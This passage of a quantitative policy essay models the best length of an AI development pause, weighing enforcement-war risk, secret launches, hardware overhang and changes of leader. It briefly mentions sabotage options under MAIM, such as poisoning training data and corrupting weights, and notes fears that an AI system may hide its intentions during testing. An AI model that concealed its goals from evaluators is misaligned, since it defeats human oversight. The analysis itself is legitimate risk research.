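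Patell and Guest note that experts differ dramatically on how likely such preventive conflict is. They place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme, and at the low extreme Zachary Burdette and his co-authors, who wrote the 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Patell and Guest rank these opinions without attaching probabilities, so an analyst can't get a value of κ from the ranking.

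*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy in which rivals threaten to attack each other's AI projects. Attacks could include poisoning training data, corrupting a model's weights, and interfering with a data centre's cooling or power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to spell out an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. These measures could reduce κ by keeping a strike on computers from becoming a wider war, though the threat of attack remains central to the plan.

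Experts disagree partly about what leaders will believe. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Import AI describes a dilemma, since telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. Campaigners for a ban face the same problem, because they have to convince governments that superintelligence would change everything, and some governments may conclude that they should stop a rival by force.

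Patell and Guest model a threatened state's choice between attacking a rival and holding back. Let c be the state's loss from a preventive war, V its loss if the rival came to dominate it, and p the chance of being dominated if it held back. The state holds back only if p·V ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V. In their model, p is the chance that a restrained rival turns aggressive by the time it has the power to dominate.

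In practice, a government might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival is on course to get one, and that the rival would use it. If it gave each of these an even chance, p, the probability of domination, would be one in eight, and it would attack only if war were less than an eighth as bad as domination.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that two great powers would reach that point. They make c enormous, because the victim can retaliate, and they make p smaller, because a state with a secure arsenal is hard to dominate. Whether arsenals would stay secure is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures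 could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But the paper points out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons. Nuclear weapons may therefore make a deliberate attack on a rival's data centres much less likely, but the consequences far worse if one happens.

The historical record is inconclusive. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States and its allies struck Syrian chemical-weapons facilities in 2018. None of these attacks started a war between great powers, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

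A few cases also provide little evidence about small probabilities. An analyst would need 17 comparable strikes without a catastrophe to rule out a κ of 16.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and 59 to rule out 5 percent. The record also could not include a strike that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

Fear of a rival's lead could also cause a war if nobody tried to slow AI down, and only the difference counts towards κ. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war under four scenarios:

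- It is low under an internationally coordinated halt.
- It is medium if private companies continue with little regulation, roughly as now.
- It is high if the US government races for dominance.
- It is also high if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

These are the judgments of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. If the researchers are right, an agreed halt would make war less likely than the current path does, and κ could be negative. A slowdown enforced by threats would have a positive κ. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of such threats.

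### Does the danger end with the first confrontation?

The main objection to modelling enforcement as a single shock is that one confrontation is seldom enough. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, and international inspectors were still uncovering it ten years later.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also need constant policing. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Enforcement would range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project by other means if necessary. Over several decades, enforcing any of these rules could provoke a new crisis.

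Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the catastrophic risks of AI in general, including preventive war, are not confined to a single moment and can materialise at many stages of development. Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions change with its leaders, so one government's assurances may mean little under the next. Other countries may also attribute a private company's actions to its government. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, and a single company's breach of the treaty could likewise look like a decision by its government.

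One argument for modeling enforcement as a single shock is that crises may cluster at the start. When a ban takes effect, its members have to find existing chips, through intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and move them to monitored sites. Chips made later are easier to track because few factories can make them. The first confrontation also shows others who might refuse how the members will respond. And if the halt works, it slows the shift in power that makes a preventive attack tempting. These arguments are plausible but untested, because no ban on AI has ever existed.

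The reply can hold even if some crises come later. The best length for a pause depends on how much enforcement danger remains near its planned end, because that is what one more year of waiting adds. If the danger starts at 2.5 percent a year and halves about every 17 months, it totals about 5 percent and has almost vanished by year ten, so the best pause in the base case is still 30 years. If it starts at 0.5 percent a year and halves every seven years, the eventual total is the same, but enough danger remains late in the pause to shorten the best length to about 27 years.

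## What changes if enforcement adds danger in every year of the pause?

A halt that lasts for decades needs inspectors for decades, and their work may never become routine. If policing stays equally dangerous throughout, every extra year of safety research brings another year of exposure to that danger. The annual enforcement hazard, e, describes this case. With no enforcement shock and no post-resumption risk, the success probability is

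W(T) = exp[−(λ + e)T] · (1 − p0·exp(−rT)).

Enforcement now plays the same mathematical role as the background hazard, so the derivation follows the basic model with λ + e in place of λ:

dW/dT = exp[−(λ + e)T] · [r·P(T) − (λ + e)·(1 − P(T))].

As before, waiting stops paying when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

P = (λ + e)/(λ + e + r),

and the best pause length is

T* = (1/r) · ln[p0(λ + e + r)/(λ + e)].

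When enforcement is more dangerous, the planner should launch sooner and accept more launch risk. The table applies the formulas to the base case. Its figures are illustrative, as are any worked numbers below that aren't credited to a source.

| Annual enforcement hazard (e) | Launch risk accepted | Best pause (years) | Success probability with the best pause | Success probability with a 30-year pause |
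|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 23.2 | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 12.6 | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 7.0 | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| 2% | 17.4% | 1.4 | 80.2% | 52.7% |
| 2.4% | 20.0% | 0 | 80.0% | 46.8% |

If enforcement adds danger every year, shortening the pause is a sensible compromise because it reduces the total danger. It would not help if all the danger came at the start. Keeping to the original plan can be a serious mistake, since a 30-year pause is worse than launching immediately if e exceeds about 0.6 percent.

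No pause is worthwhile if the first moment of waiting already does more harm than good, which happens when e reaches

r·p0/(1 − p0) − λ.

In the base case the threshold is 0.025 − 0.001, or 2.4 percent a year. It rises steeply with the danger of AI, from about 0.4 percent a year if the launch risk today is 5 percent to about 30 percent a year if that risk is 75 percent. It also rises with the speed of safety research, to about 26 percent a year at the rate implied by Gan's calibration.

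### Why the first half-point matters most

An enforcement hazard of 0.5 percent a year shortens the best pause by more than 17 years. Raising the hazard to 1 percent shortens it by fewer than 6 more. The second increase has less effect because the background hazard in the base case is only 0.1 percent, so the first half-point multiplies the total yearly danger by six, while the second less than doubles it. The best pause depends on the logarithm of that total, and each doubling shortens the pause by about seven years while the total is small compared with r.

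The late years of a long pause also bring the least benefit. In year 20 of the base case, research lowers launch risk by only 0.27 percentage points a year, which is more than the background hazard of 0.1 points but less than a combined background and enforcement hazard of 0.6 points. In the first year, research lowers launch risk by about 2 points, so the enforcement hazard would have to be much larger for that year to add more risk than it removes.

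A small enforcement hazard matters more when the background hazard is low. With McAleese's total of 0.003 percent a year for state risks, the best pause was 65 years, and an enforcement hazard of 0.1 percent a year would cut it to 30. But if an agreement calmed the rivals enough to halve the background hazard in the base case, the enforcement hazard would be negative and the best pause would lengthen to 37 years.

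### A doubled death rate in Bostrom's model

Bostrom models a similar case, in which the extra danger comes from near-AGI systems rather than from enforcement. He normally assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, or a yearly death rate of 1 in 40. In this case, the rate doubles to 1 in 20 once AGI is available and stays there until launch. The best pauses become shorter, but he calls the effect "fairly modest" and expects a larger one if the danger rose further.

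This increase of 2.5 percentage points a year would rule out any pause in the base case above. It has less effect in Bostrom's model partly because he already counts large losses from waiting. He includes ordinary deaths and, in this variation, discounts the future by 3 percent a year. When life after a successful launch is good enough, his rule for the acceptable launch risk has the same form as Binder's, with the death rate plus the discount rate in place of λ. Doubling the death rate raises that sum from 5.5 to 8 percent, an increase of less than half. If safety research proceeded at 0.10 a year, that change would shorten a pause by at most a little over two years.

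The other reason is the early burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects. He mentions it when explaining why a steep fall in the death rate would lengthen pauses only moderately, but it also limits the effect of a rise. Suppose that in Binder's model, research reduces launch risk at a rate of 1.0 a year for one year and 0.02 a year after that, with the other inputs unchanged. Without enforcement, the best pause is about 23 years. For any enforcement hazard between about 0.06 and 7.8 percent a year, the best pause is exactly one year. The planner doesn't need a precise estimate of e within that range, because only the first year of research is worth the added danger.

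### Gan's value of a month

Gan derives a condition for whether one more month of pause is worth taking. It applies to a laboratory that pauses and then follows the same path it would have followed anyway. The value of the month, in cumulative hazard saved, is

m·A − w.

A month of safety research lowers the total risk if m·A is greater than w, where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the proportional rate at which a month of research reduces that hazard, and w is the hazard of keeping the current system in use for that month.

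In Gan's scenario, the hazard ahead at the start is 1.386, equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. During a pause, research reduces that hazard at a rate of 8.6 percent a month, while the existing system adds 0.002 a month. A month of pause at the start therefore lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, because the system in use becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for research to remove. After month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff, a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

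How long pausing stays worthwhile depends somewhat on how the laboratory uses its idle computers. If it moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, the first month saves 0.255 and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed and pausing stays worthwhile only until month 14.8.

A 12-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.875, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. That reduction is less than twelve times 0.117 because each month of research acts on a hazard that earlier months have already reduced.

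Gan's w does not include any danger from enforcement, but one is easy to add. The calculation must then count a catastrophic war as well as the loss of control over AI that Gan studies. Safety research makes AI systems less dangerous but does not prevent a war over inspections, so the full enforcement hazard applies in all twelve months. The pause breaks even when that hazard is 0.875/12, or about 0.073 a month, which amounts to a 58 percent chance of catastrophe from enforcement alone over the year. If the laboratory used the idle computers for safety research, the break-even hazard would be about 0.10 a month.

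A planner should shorten the pause even if the enforcement hazard is well below break-even. By the end of the twelfth month, the value of another month has fallen to about 0.042, so a full year is too long if enforcement adds more hazard than that each month. At the break-even level of 0.073 a month, a year-long pause has no net benefit, but a pause of five and a half months would still reduce cumulative hazard by about 0.11.

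These thresholds are so high because the scenario assumes both a very dangerous technology and very productive research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, the highest survey median Gan cites, and research were just as productive, the year-long pause would break even at an added danger of about 0.0055 a month, or between 6 and 7 percent a year.

### How large could the yearly danger be?

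An analyst can estimate e by multiplying the number of crises a year by the chance that each one ends in disaster. Suppose that inspectors or intelligence agencies make one serious accusation every two years, that one accusation in fifty leads to nuclear war, and that civilisation never recovers from one such war in five. Then e is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent a year, and the best pause in the base case is about 19 years. The chance of a nuclear war during that pause would be roughly 17 percent, but W leaves out most of this risk because civilisation recovers from four such wars in five.

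Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.001 percent a year. An enforcement hazard of 0.5 percent a year would be 500 times as large. If his estimate is right, policing a ban would have to be far more dangerous than the ordinary nuclear standoff to reach the table's hazards above 0.1 percent. But his estimate doesn't describe a world in which governments expect superintelligence to decide who dominates whom, and it could be too low even for the present one.

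The relevant yearly risks from enforcement are too small to measure from experience. Ruling out a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. Even if policing AI were exactly as dangerous as policing nuclear technology, the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, would rule out only rates above about 5 percent a year. That is twice the rate at which pausing stops being worthwhile in the base case.

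### Secret launches during a ban

A hidden programme creates two dangers. If other countries discover it, or wrongly believe that they have, the accusation may start a war, and that risk belongs in e. If they don't discover it, the programme may launch a superintelligence while everyone else is pausing. A secret launch might succeed, so counting every one as a catastrophe would overstate the danger.

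Let q be the yearly chance of a secret launch and Ps the chance that such a launch ends in catastrophe. Suppose also that a safe secret launch counts as a success. Leaving aside other enforcement hazards, the planner should stop waiting when

r·P = λ(1 − P) + q(Ps − P).

The new term is the chance of a secret launch multiplied by how much riskier it is than an open launch at the same date. If both were equally risky, the possibility of a secret launch would give the planner no reason to hurry. Solving for P gives a target launch risk of (λ + q·Ps)/(λ + q + r).

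With a 2 percent yearly chance of a secret launch, the best pause in the base case depends heavily on how careful the hidden developers are:

- If their launch is as risky as one today, at 20 percent, the best pause is about 16 years.
- If the risk is 50 percent, it is about 8 years.
- If every secret launch ends in catastrophe, it is 1.4 years, the same as for an ordinary enforcement hazard of 2 percent.

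As long as secret launches are no riskier than a launch today, some pause remains worthwhile however likely secret launches are, because at worst they bring back the risk the world would have faced without a pause. The danger is that a ban leaves the work to less careful people. Bostrom lists this shift among the ways a pause could backfire, and it would raise Ps. Published safety research could lower Ps, since hidden developers can read it too.

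How many governments would cheat depends on what they believe about AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in an essay on restraining AI development. A country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has good reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country may prefer to hold back even if nobody is inspecting it.

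This makes the situation less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. But Carlsmith grants that leaders who don't believe in the danger might race anyway. A ban is therefore most likely to be broken by governments that joined for reasons other than fear of AI, such as pressure from the United States and China.

Secret work may also become easier as the ban goes on. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase the capabilities of models trained with a given amount of computation, so their treaty restricts research as well as chips. If the cost of training a dangerous system halved every year, a project that cost $100 million at the start of a ban would cost about $100,000 ten years later. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware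 and nobody can control it.

### Pauses that become permanent

A yearly chance that the ban becomes permanent also belongs in e. A moratorium can be lifted or become permanent. Biologists began a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. These cases are too few and too different from AI for us to estimate a yearly rate from them.

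A pause on AI could outlast its purpose because officials demand proof of safety that nobody can provide. If they mainly fear that a system may hide its intentions, even years of good behaviour in tests might not satisfy them. They may also fear a sudden jump in capability when work resumes, and that fear could grow with every extension. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might support the pause regardless of safety. The surveillance needed to sustain a long pause could also make the government that runs it harder to remove.

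The main reply is that a permanent ban would be very hard to maintain. A country that left it could become enormously rich, and more countries could leave as training became cheaper. Governments that saw others getting ahead would be under pressure to lift the ban. These pressures make a permanent ban less likely by making secret or openly defiant development more likely. A critic of a pause should therefore not assume high rates for both the danger of a permanent ban and the danger of secret or defiant development.

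In the base case, with no other enforcement hazard, a pause has to last more than 220 years before it becomes worse than launching at once. A ban that runs for 60 years instead of 30 lowers the probability of success by only 2 percentage points. In this model, extending a ban by a few decades is therefore a small mistake, and only a ban that lasts for centuries is permanent enough to be comparable to a fatal war. But if enforcement itself adds a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, a pause becomes worse than launching at once after about 36 years, and at 1 percent after about 17.

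If support for the ban hardens gradually, each additional year makes the ban more likely to become permanent. If the danger is instead that officials might refuse to let the ban lapse on its expiry date, it is a one-time risk and gives no reason to choose an earlier date.

Carlsmith thinks restraint should probably leave room for safety research and for approving systems that are safe enough, which would give officials a procedure for ending the pause. He warns that international restraint of this kind tends to concentrate power over AI development, but he still thinks limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. That view fits the base case, in which the earliest years of research remove the most risk.

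### When the danger rises or falls

Nothing requires the yearly danger to stay constant. If it changes over time, the planner should wait until

r·P(T) = [λ + e(T)] · (1 − P(T)),

where e(T) is the enforcement hazard at the moment of launch.

The hazard in the first year of enforcement is a poor guide to how long a pause should last, because the hazard may rise or fall later. If it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every five years as inspectors gain experience, the best pause in the base case is about 28 years, compared with 7 if it stays at 1 percent. If it starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five years, the best pause is about 12 years, compared with 23 if it stays at 0.1 percent.

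A rate that starts high and falls quickly behaves almost like a one-time shock. If the rate starts at 5 percent a year and halves every year, the total hazard over all time is 0.05/ln 2, or about 0.072. This corresponds to a one-time shock of 1 − exp(−0.072), or about 7 percent. The best pause is again 30 years.

If enforcement adds danger at such a rate, waiting does more harm than good for roughly the first 16 months, and a pause must last at least about 3.3 years to be better than launching at once. If the same total danger came as a single shock, the minimum would be 3.8 years. A planner who looked only one year ahead would never start the pause, even though pausing for the full 30 years would raise the probability of success from 80 to about 89 percent. Asking only whether one more year is worthwhile can therefore give the wrong answer when the danger is about to fall.

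Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, policing hardware could become safer over time while policing research became more dangerous. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices that could monitor chips with fewer inspections, which would mean fewer confrontations. But the list of restricted research might grow, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect ideas. The limits on training might also need revising as algorithms improve, and each revision would reopen the question of what every country may do.

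## What changes if a pause makes AI more dangerous afterwards?

Even if a pause doesn't lead to war, it can do harm later if it leaves developers with much faster chips or puts someone less careful in the lead. This post-resumption risk makes the launch more dangerous but doesn't change the danger of waiting. An analyst can add it to Binder's model in at least four ways, and depending on which they choose, the best option is a longer pause, a much shorter one or no pause at all.

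The table gives one example of each, starting from the base case. As before, the figures are illustrative unless a source is named. Launching today avoids all of these harms and still has an 80 percent chance of success.

| Effect of the pause | Launch risk after T years | Example | Best pause (years) | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p0·exp(−rT) | – | 30 | 96.1% |
| Adds a fixed amount, a | p0·exp(−rT) + a | a = 5 points | 31 | 91.2% |
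| Adds an amount, b, for every year of pause | p0·exp(−rT) + bT | b = 0.5 points | 12 | 86.9% |
| Multiplies the remaining risk by M | M·p0·exp(−rT) | M = 1.5 | 34 | 95.7% |
| Slows the yearly fall in risk by o | p0·exp[−(r − o)T] | o = 0.05 | 46 | 93.6% |

### Added risk that research cannot remove

Suppose that during the pause an army takes over AI development, and that its generals might later use an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Research into making AI obedient does nothing about that danger, so it stays the same size however long the pause lasts. The success probability is

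W(T) = exp(−λT) · (1 − a − p0·exp(−rT)),

and the best pause is

T* = (1/r) · ln[p0(λ + r)/(λ(1 − a))].

The only new term is 1 − a. If a pause adds 5 percentage points to the risk from AI, this term lengthens the best pause by about six months, because slightly less is lost to the background hazard when a launch is less likely to go well. Otherwise the added risk has almost the same effect as an enforcement shock. No pause is worthwhile if the added risk exceeds 16.6 points, compared with 16.7 percent for a shock. The shortest worthwhile pause is about three years with 5 points of added risk, compared with 2.5 years with a 5 percent shock. The shock does slightly less harm because some of the futures it destroys would have been lost to AI anyway.

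If the addition grows by b each year, the planner should stop waiting when

r·p0·exp(−rT) = b + λ(1 − P(T)),

where P(T) is the whole launch risk, including the addition. Each further year now brings a further harm, as it does with an annual enforcement hazard. At half a point a year the best pause is 12.2 years, close to the 12.6 years for an annual hazard of 0.5 percent, and above 1.9 points a year no pause is worthwhile. But a world that never launched would never face the added launch risk, whereas it would face an annual enforcement hazard for as long as enforcement continued.

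### Why a higher risk can call for a longer pause

A constant multiplier describes a danger that research can still reduce. Perhaps developers restart in a hurry, and at any given level of safety knowledge their launch is one and a half times as risky. Replacing p0 by M·p0 in the basic formula gives

T* = (1/r) · ln[M·p0(λ + r)/λ],

which is the old best pause plus ln(M)/r. For M = 1.5 the extra time is 10 · ln(1.5), or about four years, so the best pause grows from 30 years to 34.

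When the pause raises the starting launch risk from 20 to 30 percent, the planner pauses for longer. The planner's target for launch risk, λ/(λ + r), is about 1 percent whatever the starting point, and research takes four more years to reach it from 30 percent than from 20. Those years add exposure to the background hazard, so the pause's probability of success falls from 96.1 to 95.7 percent.

The loss is small only because the planner waits. With M = 1.5, launching today succeeds 80 percent of the time and a one-year pause succeeds 72.8 percent of the time. A pause has to last about 4.2 years to be better than none. A government that cut its pause short because it feared a reckless restart would still get the reckless restart, and would lose the research that could have compensated for it. Once a pause has begun, someone who opposed it because of this risk should want it to last longer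 than its supporters had planned.

In the base case, no constant multiplier makes a long pause worthless. Even at M = 5, which would make a launch at the very start of the pause certain to fail, the best pause lasts 46 years and succeeds 94.5 percent of the time. But if waiting were more dangerous, with a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the best pause without a multiplier would succeed 84 percent of the time, and a multiplier above about 1.6 would make every pause worse than launching today. The formula would still give a best pause of nearly 13 years, so an analyst who uses it has to compare its answer with an immediate launch.

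### An overhang that compounds

The multiplier M may grow during the pause. If chips and algorithms improve by a steady proportion each year, the danger of a sudden restart might grow the same way, and M becomes exp(oT), where o is the rate at which the overhang raises launch risk. Research lowers launch risk at the rate r, so the net rate of decline is r − o.

| Overhang rate (o) | Best pause (years) | Success with the best pause | Success with a 30-year pause |
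|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.05 | 46 | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.08 | 72 | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| 0.09 | 79 | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| 0.095 | 36 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.096 | 0 | 80.0% | 79.8% |

A moderate overhang lengthens the best pause because research takes longer to bring risk down to a low level. As the overhang, o, approaches r, each year of pausing reduces risk so little that even a small background hazard outweighs the benefit. An increase in o of less than 0.01 then cuts the best pause from 79 years to zero.

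Bostrom found the same pattern when he varied r, the speed of safety research. For an initial risk of 80 percent, his basic formula gives a best delay of about 14 years when r is 0.10, about 20 years when r is 0.02, 14 years again when r is 0.01, and no delay when r is 0.005. An overhang slows net progress, which has the same effect as lowering r. Whether it lengthens or shortens the best delay therefore depends on how fast research was to begin with.

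A planner who is unsure how fast the overhang grows would gain little from the long pauses in the table and could lose a good deal. At an overhang rate of 0.09, waiting 79 years instead of 30 raises the success probability by only 1.3 points. If the true rate were 0.10, research would make no headway, and a 79-year pause would succeed only 74 percent of the time.

A real overhang would probably also level off, since chips cannot keep improving at today's pace forever. If the multiplier rose to 1.5 over the first ten years and then stayed there, the best pause would be 34 years, the same as with a constant multiplier.

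### Is a faster restart more dangerous?

Overhang arguments usually assume that faster progress is riskier. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If work after a pause goes k times as fast, each step takes 1/k of the time, so the step's total hazard is multiplied by k^(ζ − 1). For small risks, this factor is roughly M. If ζ is 1, the factor is 1 and the overhang does no harm.

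Gan models a laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start of an 18-month takeoff and whose safety research achieves nothing. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it develops faster afterwards. Gan's formula implies that the remaining development takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the laboratory finishes about five months late. The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends less time holding each dangerous system. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory already has a dangerous system by then and holds it throughout the pause.

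That result assumes that the hazard of training a stronger model is proportional to speed, which is the same as setting ζ to 1 for that part of the danger. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart could add risk if the hazard rose more steeply. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much available computing power could grow during a pause. If a pause lasted three years and Nvidia released three generations of chips in that time, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, so a 64-fold increase would make research eight times as fast.

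If ζ were 1.2, an eightfold speed-up would give an M of about 1.5, and a three-year pause would lower the success probability in the base case from 80 to about 77 percent. If ζ were 1, the same pause would raise it to about 85 percent. There is no good estimate of ζ for AI, so even people who agree about the chips can disagree about whether the pause would be a mistake.

The compounding case is even more sensitive. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory's research capacity doubles every year. If that growth continued throughout a pause and developers used all of the capacity at the restart, o would be about 0.69 · (ζ − 1), and a ζ of 1.14 would be enough to rule out any pause in the base case.

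But developers need not use all the computing power that accumulates during a pause. Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the normal development path exactly while using one eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of one half. A rule that limited this share after the pause would keep M close to 1, even if developers had many new chips. Someone would have to enforce the rule just as every developer became free to race again, which would bring back some of the yearly risk from enforcement that ending the pause was supposed to remove.

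### Would chips and algorithms keep improving?

The size of the jump also depends on what happens to the industry during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and a laboratory that stops catches up with the curve when it restarts. In the other, the laboratory resumes at its old speed and stays behind by the length of the pause. The author expects the truth to lie between the two but does not know where. Nobody knows whether very rapid growth would follow a pause on AI, so *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents in technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines.

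*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that the overhang argument puts a second-order effect ahead of a first-order one. A pause directly gives researchers more time, and the rebound matters only if it is so fast that they have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches a given capability than they would have without the pause. The essay accepts that second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but argues against assuming this without looking at the details.

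In Binder's model, a pause of T years makes launch risk higher than it would have been without the pause only if M is greater than exp(rT). In the base case, M would have to exceed 1.35 for a three-year pause and 2.7 for a ten-year pause. If research were as fast as Gan's calibration implies, M would have to exceed 20 even for a three-year pause. The overhang argument is therefore strongest when the pause is short and research is slow, and it is weak when research goes well.

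Critics also doubt that chips would improve on schedule. AI developers are the chipmakers' largest customers, so if they stopped training bigger models, there would be less money for new factories and designs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how, even without a ban, investors wait to see what products earn before deciding whether to invest more. A ban on stronger models would interrupt that cycle, but companies would still need chips to run the models they already had, and a cheaper chip would still attract buyers. A ban would therefore probably slow the growth of computing power without stopping it, which reduces o but leaves it above zero.

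Progress in algorithms may matter more. A pause might cap only the largest training runs, leaving everyone free to make smaller ones more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now needs a thousand times the computation allowed by the treaty they propose would come within the limit in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

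Scher and colleagues think their treaty's limits on research are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and intelligence agencies and inspectors could track them through interviews and whistleblowers. Their treaty is less strict about hardware. Factories could go on making chips as long as the coalition tracked them, so computing power would keep accumulating. If the chips and factories were dismantled, a country leaving the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep existing AI services available.

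McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress so that when superintelligence first becomes affordable, only a few large and visible laboratories can build it. McAleese doubts this is practical, since chipmakers have strong reasons to keep improving their chips. The opposite remedy is to encourage the big laboratories to buy so many chips that no overhang can form, but this would bring superintelligence closer and leave less time for safety research.

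So a treaty that controlled both chips and research could keep o low. But a weaker pause is easier to agree on, and capping only the largest training runs would leave most of the overhang in place. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, which supports pacing AI, still warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

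### Who leads when work resumes?

A pause can also change who launches. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower advances partly through its own research, at speed v, and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap between them each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/v)

months. The follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped.

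Losing the lead adds to launch risk only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one. Suppose a pause has an even chance of handing the lead to developers whose launch is twice as risky. Then M is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.5. This calculation assumes that the new leader uses the safety research done during the pause. If it doesn't, the extra danger behaves more like a fixed addition. For example, a 10 percent chance that the lead passes to developers who always run a 50 percent launch risk adds 5 percentage points, and a longer pause doesn't reduce that addition. The same change of leader could therefore justify a longer pause or no pause, depending on whether the new leader uses the research. If the chance of losing the lead also rose with every year of pause, the added risk would grow too, which would favour ending the pause early.

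Gan finds that slowing the leader can backfire when the follower races. Two domestic rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement that researchers work with older models, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance of one. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers spread the delay more evenly over the takeoff.

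A joint pause keeps the capability gap between leader and follower fixed, but shortens the time the follower would need to close it. As computing power grows, the follower could close the same gap in 8.6 months after a one-year pause and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause. A leader that discovered a serious fault soon after the restart would therefore have less time to stop again without being overtaken. A follower that cheated would not necessarily finish first, though. In Gan's model, once the follower has passed the leader, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. If the leader waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower secretly keeps working, the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6.

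Finishing first may not be enough for safety. After a two-year joint pause, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 7 percent if the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, and 79 percent if the other goes on to finish too. The follower is so dangerous partly because Gan assumes it gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Most of that danger would exist even without a pause.

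Moving AI development into military programmes would also change who leads it. If a pause exempts national security, Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Poor alignment work would multiply the existing risk, though research done elsewhere could help to correct it. The risk of a coup is closer to a fixed amount added to the total. There is little evidence on how likely any of this is. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but might be built as governments recognised what superintelligence would mean for them.

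### Lost experience with weaker systems

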